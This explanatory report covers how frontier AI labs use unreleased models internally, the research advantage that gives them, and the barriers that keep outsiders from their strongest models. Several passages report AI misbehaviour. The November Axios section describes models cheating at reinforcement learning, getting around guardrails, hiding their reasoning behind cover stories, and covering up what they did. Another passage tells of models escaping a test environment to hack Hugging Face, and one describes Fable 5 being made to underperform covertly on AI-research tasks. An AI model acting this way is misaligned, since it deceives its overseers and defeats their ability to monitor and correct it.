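# Internal use of unreleased frontier AI models and the advantage it gives leading labs

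## What internal use of unreleased models is and how it speeds research

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and test large AI models, then sell access to most of them. Their own staff start working with a model weeks or months before the first customer does, and some models are never sold. Much of this work is AI research, in which the models write training software, prepare data and check results. A company with a stronger private model may therefore build its next model faster than a competitor that can use only models on the market. Some people who follow the industry think this keeps careful companies ahead of reckless ones. Others think it entrenches whichever company is ahead, careful or not, and a third group would limit internal use itself, more than release.

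Frontier labs are companies that train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Internal deployment is the use of a lab's own model for the lab's own work, either by its staff or by its automated agents (models set up to carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it. This report uses the broader sense because the narrower one is poorly suited to cases where a lab gives a model to a few partners while its own engineers keep using it, as happened in the best-documented case.

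In a limited external release, a lab gives a model to a few chosen organisations. Public deployment means that any paying or free user can use the model, even if the lab blocks certain topics. The internal-public gap is the difference, measured in months or in capability, between the best model a lab uses itself and the best one the public can use.

### One model from training to release

Outsiders can follow Claude Mythos Preview through nearly every stage, mainly because of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results published with the model. In pretraining, the model learned from a very large body of data, including web pages and text written by other AI models. In post-training, Anthropic shaped it into an assistant with the behaviour it wanted. Engineers saved snapshots during training and also kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Staff first received an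 early version and then later ones, so there is no single day on which training ended and use began.

Early signs in training pointed to a large jump in the model's ability. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems, so for the first time it held a model back from its staff for a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model acts against its developers' intentions. The model passed, and Anthropic opened it to wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

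Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic also gave it to outside testers, including government bodies. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available and would offer it to partner organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic notes in a footnote that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision.

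Anthropic released the model publicly on 9 June, in an altered form. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has added safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

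### What a lab does with the model in the meantime

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company uses Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and has deployed it widely across research, model training, security and safeguards. People follow some of this work closely, but not all of it.

Coding is the most obvious of these uses. A large training run needs a lot of software to clean the data, spread the computation over many chips, save progress, recover from crashes and score the result. An engineer describes a change to this software, and the model, running as an agent, reads and edits the relevant files, runs the tests and uses the error messages to fix its work until the tests pass. Then a person or another model reviews the change. Stix and colleagues note that Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024. AI Frontiers'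 *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that the company trained on proprietary data and keeps for its own engineers.

The same loop extends to running experiments. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Testing this means training several small models on different mixes and comparing them. An agent can write the configuration files, start the runs, restart any that crash and have a table of scores ready by morning. Mythos Preview has the means to do this kind of work, because Anthropic uses it extensively as an autonomous agent with access to computing resources, though without permission to change who has access to what. Anthropic says the model is highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, but not fully reliable at them. Using agents this way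 saves researchers time and shortens the gaps between experiments, though the chips run no faster.

A strong model can also write training data for a later or smaller one, such as problems with worked solutions or programs with tests. The lab filters out the bad samples and trains on the rest. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation.

A lab can also use its strongest model to grade answers when training a new one. In reinforcement learning, the new model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can score arithmetic but not a research plan, and human graders are slow and expensive. The lab can instead have its strongest model score the answers directly, or use that model's judgements to train a separate "reward model" that does the scoring.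 A better grader improves the new model's training, though the grader's mistakes are passed on too.

Anthropic may have used an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for both data generation and grading in 2024. When it released the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, it promised the larger Opus later in the year. In October it released the family's small model and an improved Sonnet, but not Opus, and the promise disappeared from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays an explanation from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries: Anthropic had finished training Opus, found that it performed well, and used it to generate synthetic data and for reward modelling, which improved Sonnet significantly. Bloomberg and The Information, however, had reported that recent large training runs had disappointed the labs.

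Understanding AI suggests that both accounts could be true. Large models cost more to run. Anthropic charged 75 dollars per million output tokens (fragments of words) for the older Claude 3 Opus and 15 dollars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a lab that has moved most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one. But if the unreleased Opus had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have sold it anyway at a high price, much as OpenAI had just begun to charge 200 dollars a month for its top tier. This explanation is persuasive for 2024, but it assumes that a lab wants to sell its best model, which was not the case with Mythos Preview.

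The remaining use is designing the successor, which involves deciding which ideas deserve an experiment, interpreting the results, and choosing what goes into the next big training run. This work is the hardest to hand over to a model and probably matters most, since the labs' scarcest employees do it. If models learn to do it, Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" dynamic in which the leading company is best placed to extend its lead. The mechanism is usually called compounding, because a better model speeds up research, which produces a still better model. Lesser uses also contribute to this, because the code, data and grades that models produce all go into the successor. However, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5.1, a public model from September 2026, remained well below the company's human researchers and that its ability to accelerate internal research was in line with current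 trends.

### Some dated gaps

From 24 February, Anthropic's partners waited 42 days for the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the public waited 105 days for Fable 5. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, treat the Mythos case as typical of a practice in which labs use their most advanced models for weeks or months before a possible release. Most outsiders did not know that Mythos Preview existed until late March, when Fortune (2026) quoted from a draft of Anthropic's announcement exposed by a data leak.

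Fable 5 belongs to a newer model, so the 105 days measure how long the public waited for a Mythos-class model. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, and Anthropic had never formally planned that it would, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Before April, Anthropic was already sharing it with an even smaller group of outsiders while testing it in-house.

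The gap remained after Fable 5's public release on 9 June. In August Anthropic published a risk report covering events up to 15 July, 36 days after that release, which disclosed a stronger model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily, and the company wrote that it had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's researchers use the model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. These are much the same uses as for Mythos Preview.

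This newer gap looks smaller in terms of capability. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates Model 2's lead of only 1.5 points on the company's own capability index with about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool a full set of general skills. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Since the older Mythos model beat the newer one, it would be unwise to rely heavily on that test.

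OpenAI's gaps between internal use and public release are harder to date. In the summer of 2025 it had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a prestigious competition for school students. GPT-5 went on sale that August, but the public would have to wait months for the olympiad model, AI Frontiers reported at the time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, and on 8 September it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). It is not publicly known when staff began to use that model, so outsiders cannot tell how long the gap was.

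### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control.

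The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and as models improve they get better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safety guardrails. The second is that researchers have long monitored models by relying on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a cover story instead.

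This has set off an argument inside both companies and among researchers elsewhere. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders would go further and stop training new models, while others think the control problem is fixable. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises a middle course, in which outsiders would reach the strongest systems only through products limited to business, scientific or mathematical uses, without getting their full capabilities. Employees also told Mills that they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety.

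An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed the internal-only proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models as well as release, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. An incident in July 2026 supported Anthropic's point about internal models, when unreleased models broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

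Much of the story cannot be checked. The sources are anonymous, and readers cannot tell how many come from each company or how many have worked with the models directly. The story gives no model name, date or score to support the phrase "far more powerful." The last available figures, for Model 2, show a modest improvement, so either the labs made large advances between July and November or the phrase is imprecise. Mills points to some evidence for large advances. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from a Claude model that the company keeps for research, and OpenAI produced hundreds of proofs with help from a private model of its own. Outsiders can inspect a proof, but they cannot tell from it how much human guidance or computing power was used.

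On-the-record statements partly support the claims about concealment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in April that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively covered up what they were doing. "Rare cases" is much weaker than what the November sources describe. The charge about profits is an opinion about motives, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the story includes no response to it from the executives concerned.

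### Who is on the outside

How much a lab gains from a private model depends on whom one compares it with. A little arithmetic helps. Call the research speedup *s* the number of times faster that AI research goes with a given model than with no AI help. Over a gap of *g* months, a leader with speedup $s_L$ does as much research as it would have done in $g \cdot s_L$ unaided months, and a follower with speedup $s_F$ does $g \cdot s_F$. The leader's gain, in months of unaided research, is

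$$g\,(s_L - s_F)$$

With hypothetical speedups of 1.5 and 1.3 and the 3.5 months from the Mythos case, the formula gives 0.7 months, or about three weeks. It leaves out compounding and assumes the two organisations are otherwise equal, which they rarely are. But it shows that the follower's speedup matters as much as the leader's.

Rival frontier labs also have unreleased models, so for them $s_F$ depends on those models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's researchers had Model 2, while OpenAI's had Astra, still unreleased, and soon had something stronger. If two such labs have equally good private models, neither gains an advantage over the other, however long the public waits. The 105 days are therefore almost no guide to Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI. That advantage would depend on the difference between the two labs' private models, and each lab can only guess how good the other's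 is.

A smaller lab that depends on public models is in a much worse position because it faces the full gap between internal and public models. It works with an older model, under any restrictions attached to it, and pays the list price, which for Fable 5 is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. It cannot start distilling from a model it cannot query, so every month of delay also postpones its cheapest way of catching up. The disadvantage recurs with every generation because the leader moves to a new private model soon after each release, as Anthropic did with Model 2. AI Frontiers asks why a company would give competitors the tools that speed its own research. Withholding them holds back smaller labs, but it has much less effect on a rival that has built comparable tools, which is usually the competitor the leader is worried about.

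Academic and independent safety researchers also work at the speed that public models allow, but this matters less to them than access, since most are not trying to build a frontier model. They need to study the strongest models, and a lab decides who may study an unreleased one. Anthropic gave several outside groups access to Mythos Preview, including Eleos AI Research, which examined questions of model welfare. Other groups receive documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For that assessment, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results from its monitoring for signs of accelerated research, and the questions from its staff survey. METR could judge the argument Anthropic based on this material, but Anthropic chose what to share. Researchers without such an arrangement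 have to wait for release. If labs keep their strongest models for internal use only, as some of their employees now propose, the outside researchers best equipped to test whether those models hide their reasoning will not be able to do so.

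## How outsiders are kept from using the strongest models for AI research

Outside researchers can still be at a disadvantage after a lab releases a model, because the lab can stop customers from using it to build other models, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is the mildest barrier now in use. The strictest is not releasing the model at all. Access for chosen partners and contracts that forbid competing work fall between the two.

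A lab that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to enforce rules on how outsiders use it. Anthropic's customers, for example, cannot use Model 2 on a training problem, whatever they promise to do with the results. If a lab instead gives outsiders restricted access, it has to decide who may use the model, or for what, and then check that they comply.

### Access for chosen partners

Anthropic gives vetted partners access to its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. By June 2026 the company had extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners.

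Google, a frontier lab and one of Anthropic's main rivals, is in a programme that most AI researchers cannot join, but the programme is for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 lacks the automated filters that Anthropic put on Fable 5. A partner's agreement is therefore the main thing preventing it from using Mythos 5 to improve its own training software.

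When Anthropic released the 5.1 models in September, it opened Mythos to vetted individuals as well as organisations. Biologists can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned to relax the cybersecurity limits through a second programme soon afterwards. Neither programme is designed for people who study how AI models are trained.

### Contract terms and ownership

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The consumer terms count training any AI or machine-learning model as a competing use, so they formally prohibit far more than any filter blocks.

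A contractual ban on building rival products stops only the companies that intend to obey it. To enforce its ban, Anthropic would have to work out which of its many customers writing training code are building them, then cut those customers off or sue. Anthropic gives this as a reason for adding technical limits, which also work on "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

Access can also depend on who owns the customer. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use models from several labs. The Center for AI Safety reported that on 16 June 2026 SpaceX, the parent company of the frontier lab xAI, exercised an option to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed cut-off date of 12 November.

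This decision did not widen the gap between internal and public models, because it concerned models that OpenAI sells to others. But it is much less selective than a filter. OpenAI could shut out a company that a competitor had bought without inspecting anyone's requests, and the decision also affects Cursor's customers, most of whom presumably have nothing to do with xAI.

### The limit on AI research in Claude Fable 5

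Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each request for forbidden subjects. When a user asked for help with hacking or dangerous biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic treated requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, differently.

The details were on page 13 of a 319-page system card, and Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the passage. Anthropic gave three examples of what counted:

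- building pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares data and feeds it to a model in training
- building distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many chips
- designing ML accelerators, the chips themselves.

Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: modifying the prompt; using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of the model. It also reported in the system card that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model, and that the version it launched did not increase that distress.

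Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than one in a thousand organisations, so the average programmer is unlikely to be affected. The estimate doesn't measure the effect on AI research. Few organisations train frontier models, so a limit that stopped all of their work could still affect only a small share of Anthropic's traffic.

Anthropic gave safety as its reason for the limit. It worried about speeding up AI development overall, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. The system card also describes the limit as protection against Claude itself. If the model ever tried to undermine research at another frontier lab, Anthropic would be much less likely to notice than in its own offices, so it helps if such labs have less reason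 to use Fable 5 for that research.

The choice of tasks fits what Anthropic had seen internally, where the model sped up engineering more than it improved research judgement. But Anthropic said the model fell well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress, which suggests that the help it withheld from rivals was useful but not decisive.

Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling" and the company anti-science (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with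 the AI part of their work.

Some of these complaints were about the secrecy and others about the limit itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep others from building frontier models with its product, even if the motive was partly competitive, but he called its initial approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic dropped the secrecy late on 10 June, the day after release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card on 11 June. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

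Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out that the limit itself stayed. The model's documentation had disclosed the original policy on page 13, where it was easy to miss, although Engadget wrote that it had not. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

How much a researcher loses by being moved to Opus 4.8 depends on the task. One of Anthropic's tests, which is close to the restricted work, measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Part of the difference is that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one more round of improvements; the older Opus 4.7 did better, at about 51 times. Training a small model is also very different from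 frontier work, but the result suggests that Opus 4.8 is substantially weaker at this kind of engineering. For anyone doing the restricted work, the wait for a Mythos-class model is therefore longer than the public's 105 days, because the release changed little for them.

*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page updated in the autumn, extends the restriction to Fable 5.1. The page describes a "narrow set" of tasks. Its examples still include distributed training and accelerator design, along with writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic fits its safeguards to each model's capabilities, so the same rule may not apply to its Opus models. It is unclear whether Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a similar limit.

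### Where frontier development begins

Frontier development is hard to distinguish from other AI research because small and large models need much the same software. A university group differs from a frontier lab in its purpose and budget, but neither is usually visible in the code it asks a model to fix.

These restrictions often cover safety research. A researcher who wants to test whether a model becomes safer when its training data contains nothing about making weapons needs a pretraining pipeline, which is the first of Anthropic's own examples. Someone studying how dangerous tendencies emerge during training will also need to train models, probably on many chips at once.

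Anthropic says its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it concedes in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for software developers, that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them. Even when a classifier is accurate, many of the requests it flags will be harmless if the requests it is looking for are rare. For illustration, if 1 request in 10,000 were frontier development, and the classifier caught every one but wrongly flagged 2 in 10,000 of the others, it would flag about 3 requests in 10,000, and two thirds of those would be harmless. That total matches Anthropic's original estimate, but the real proportion of flagged requests that are harmless is unknown. Anthropic warned that false positives might rise after the switch to visible blocking, but by September it said this category had one of the lowest false-positive rates.

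The hidden version would have been the most damaging for outside safety researchers. Some of them measure how well models can do AI research, because a model that is very good at it could speed up AI development dangerously. If Fable 5 had secretly underperformed on these tasks, they would have reported that it was weaker than it was, and nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected the figure. Researchers using it as an assistant could not have been sure whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the model had deliberately written poor code.

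When the switch to a weaker model is visible, outside researchers know it happened, but they still cannot measure what Fable 5 can do on the blocked tasks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so old training code can trigger one even if it has little to do with the researcher's question. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the same text may then trigger another switch.

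Safeguards are especially likely to disrupt long automated tasks, because a single flag can switch the rest of the task to the older Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary coding benchmark, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts were switched this way. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. The 20.9% figure does not measure the limit on AI research, because any of the classifiers may have triggered the switches, and the cybersecurity classifier is the most likely cause.

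False positives have also started to cost users money. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it refused before the model had written anything. Under later rules on its help page, it charges for such requests if they were refused over biology, distillation or frontier LLM development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. At Fable 5's list price, a refused request containing 200,000 tokens of code would cost $2. A company would hardly notice these charges, but they might matter to a small research group running thousands of automated requests.

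### Barriers that a government imposes

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, this was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

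The government was concerned about cybersecurity, not AI research. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several weaker models already on the market could find the same software flaws. The Center for AI Safety was less easily reassured, because Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a government could fairly ask how strong they were. Anthropic's reply is a good answer to Amazon's specific report, but it does not settle how strong the safeguards are in general.

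The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations, after the government approved this on 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners at the end of the month, so for a time it did not fully control which partners could use the model.

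OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also faced US restrictions in 2026. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, quotes a critic who complained of "ad hoc opaque politicized decisions" about who gets frontier models.

In the week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. This less prominent measure may matter more for the gap between labs and everyone else. Outside testing is valuable, but if a lab's staff keep using the model during those 30 days, the delay extends their head start over the public.

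Anthropic's own limits depend on what a customer is doing or whom it might compete with. The export controls depended on nationality and covered foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States. Unlike most barriers to frontier models, they applied to some of the people who had built the model.

### What Anthropic's own researchers could do

Anthropic does not seem to have applied the limit on Fable 5's customers to its own AI research. It reports that its staff used Mythos 5 extensively for daily research and engineering before release, and Mythos 5 has no such classifiers. In one example from the system card, a researcher who studies the inner workings of models had Claude build the tools for an experiment, run it and report the graded results. In another, Claude ran a set of tests on four internal versions of a model.

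It is very unlikely that Anthropic blocked its own engineers from the work it blocked for customers. It had already reported using Mythos Preview widely in model training, and it said the new limit was meant to restrain other developers. The system card does not quite prove that employees could do everything that customers could not, because neither example involves a pretraining pipeline or a chip design, and some of the staff sessions Anthropic sampled used Fable 5.

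In a post that Goldman quotes, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected mainly that the top lab was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. As a result, he argued, the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more unequal.

Anthropic has a reason to treat outside users differently from its own researchers. It can monitor a model far better on its own systems than on another company's, and it trusts its own safeguards more than those of unknown developers. This reasonably addresses the fear that a careless lab will build something dangerous with Claude's help, but not Anthropic's other stated worry, the overall pace of AI development, because research done inside Anthropic adds to that pace too.

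## The case that a private lead helps careful labs

Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for other AI developers partly because it trusted its own safeguards more than theirs. The same reasoning can support keeping a model entirely in-house. On this view, everyone is safer while a careful lab stays ahead, and private use of its best model helps it keep its lead.

Anthropic comes closest to holding this view, though its reasons are spread over several documents by the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

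1. Someone will build powerful AI, whether or not a particular lab takes part.
2. Some labs are more careful than others.
3. Making a powerful model safe takes time.
4. A lab with a lead can spend some of that time without a less careful rival overtaking it.
5. Private use of its best model lengthens the lead.
6. Releasing the model would speed up labs with weaker safeguards.

If this argument is right, a careful leading lab should keep its best model to itself for a while, perhaps permanently. Anthropic does not fully do this, since it sells most of its models.

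### Anthropic's stated reasons

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the usual reason for a careful lab to build frontier AI. If his company declined to build it, he writes, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian powers would end up with it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company would welcome more time to deal with AI's effects, but a slowdown that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe.

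The sixth step rests on a passage about "acceleration dynamics" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which lists ways the company's work may help other developers. They can distil its models (which its terms forbid), learn from leaked secrets, or study its models to work out how it improved them. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more. Other developers might therefore reach equally risky systems sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards."

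Anthropic offers this as a caveat to its finding that its own risks are low, not as an argument for secrecy. Secrecy would address only part of the problem, because leaks can still happen and a lab needs as many chips for a private model as for a public one.

Anthropic is also unsure whether faster AI development is bad overall. It would leave less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and to practise safeguards, and it would give governments less time to regulate. But it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Powerful AI might also arrive while labs still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals, and before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful. These last two benefits don't depend on which lab builds powerful AI first, so they count slightly in favour of helping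 followers. The sixth step is therefore weaker than it looks, even by Anthropic's own account.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defines Anthropic's "Race to the Top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to make other companies adopt them. Amodei thinks this works better when a lab is ahead, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Outsiders often attribute a bolder strategy to the company. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) describes its founding idea as building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects a similar reading, in which the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

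### How much safety work a lead can pay for

Suppose a careful lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. It stops improving its model for four months to work on safety, while the rival carries on as before. The lab is still two months ahead when it finishes. If it had started with a three-month lead, the same four months of work would leave it one month behind, and the less careful rival would be first to build whatever came next.

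A lab need not stop completely, however. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training. If *L* is the lead in months, *T* the months of safety work, and *c* the share of normal progress that the lab gives up during them, the remaining margin is

$$L - cT$$

In the example, *c* is 1. If the lab gave up only half of its progress, it would still have one month of its three-month lead after the four months.

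The value of keeping a model private depends on how much it would help the rival. In the earlier hypothetical, research speeds up by a factor of 1.5 at a lab with the private model and 1.3 at a lab with only public ones. If the leader released its model at the start of the four months, the rival would also work at 1.5. It could then cover the original six-month distance in 5.2 months, leaving the leader a final margin of 1.2 months instead of two. In this example, privacy adds about three and a half weeks to the leader's margin, provided that the rival has no comparable model.

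Step four also weakens Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab would accomplish little because it would change who the front-runner is. In the example, a lab that is six months ahead can pause alone for four months and stay in front, so the objection applies only when the pause is longer than the lead. Anthropic can hold both positions only if it thinks leads are long enough for some extra testing but too short for a pause that matters. That may well be true, but it makes a private lead much less valuable than the argument for one suggests.

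Amodei's own estimate of the time needed is far longer than four months. In 2023 he saw little point in slowing down, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now calls current models a "gold mine" of insight and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. No lab is known to have a private lead that long. He therefore proposes that labs slow down together, which would give them time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial advantage.

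### The lead over China

Even if American companies coordinate, they could still be overtaken, because Chinese developers might not take part. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes and summarises Amodei's answer that democracies can slow down only by the amount of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects that those projects would take the alignment risks that US companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily.

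This is the safety-time example with countries in place of labs. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Fortune's reporting that US companies remain months ahead in performance, which is too short a lead to allow an extra year or two of safety work. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He thinks these measures could widen it over the next three to five years. Yet he also fears that a badly aligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

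*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, complained that Amodei was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could in principle do both, since chip controls slow China without speeding up anyone else. But most of the extra lead might arrive after the period he is most worried about.

It is also doubtful how much private use of models contributes to this lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also restricts access to its models, and since September 2025 has refused companies with majority owners based in China. *America First*, by mtslive, suggests that US labs could keep their lead by slowing public releases, which would slow their internal progress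 much less. That would work if foreign labs depend heavily on public US models. The newsletter calls the idea speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from those models. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether withholding a model delays Chinese labs by weeks or months.

Bauschard's more basic objection is that "lead" can mean many things. One country may have the better model while the other has more robots or factories, and a lead in models may disappear with the next release. A very large American lead could even be dangerous, because China might think it was running out of time to respond. He cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

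Even if Amodei is right about China, his argument is about how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. It isn't a reason to prefer that Anthropic be ahead of OpenAI. If the American labs slowed down together with OpenAI in front, the lead over China would be just as large.

### Preparing defenders and speeding up safety research

Two further arguments do not require the lab to stop and wait. The first is that delaying public release gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the early weeks of Project Glasswing. Partners had 63 days, from the programme's announcement to the release of Fable 5, to start fixing them before the public could use a model of that class. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the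 same day as defenders.

This is the strongest practical argument for delay, because outsiders benefit from it directly. But it supports limited external release rather than purely internal use, since the people who maintain an operating system cannot prepare for a model like Model 2 if only Anthropic's staff can run it. The time available also depends on how long it takes a rival with weaker safeguards to release a comparable model. Extra days help only if people use them. Anthropic reports that the difficulty has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them fast enough, so after a certain point more patching staff would do more good than a longer delay.

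The second argument is that a strong private model can speed up safety research as well as capabilities. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The agents, which devised and ran their own experiments, closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

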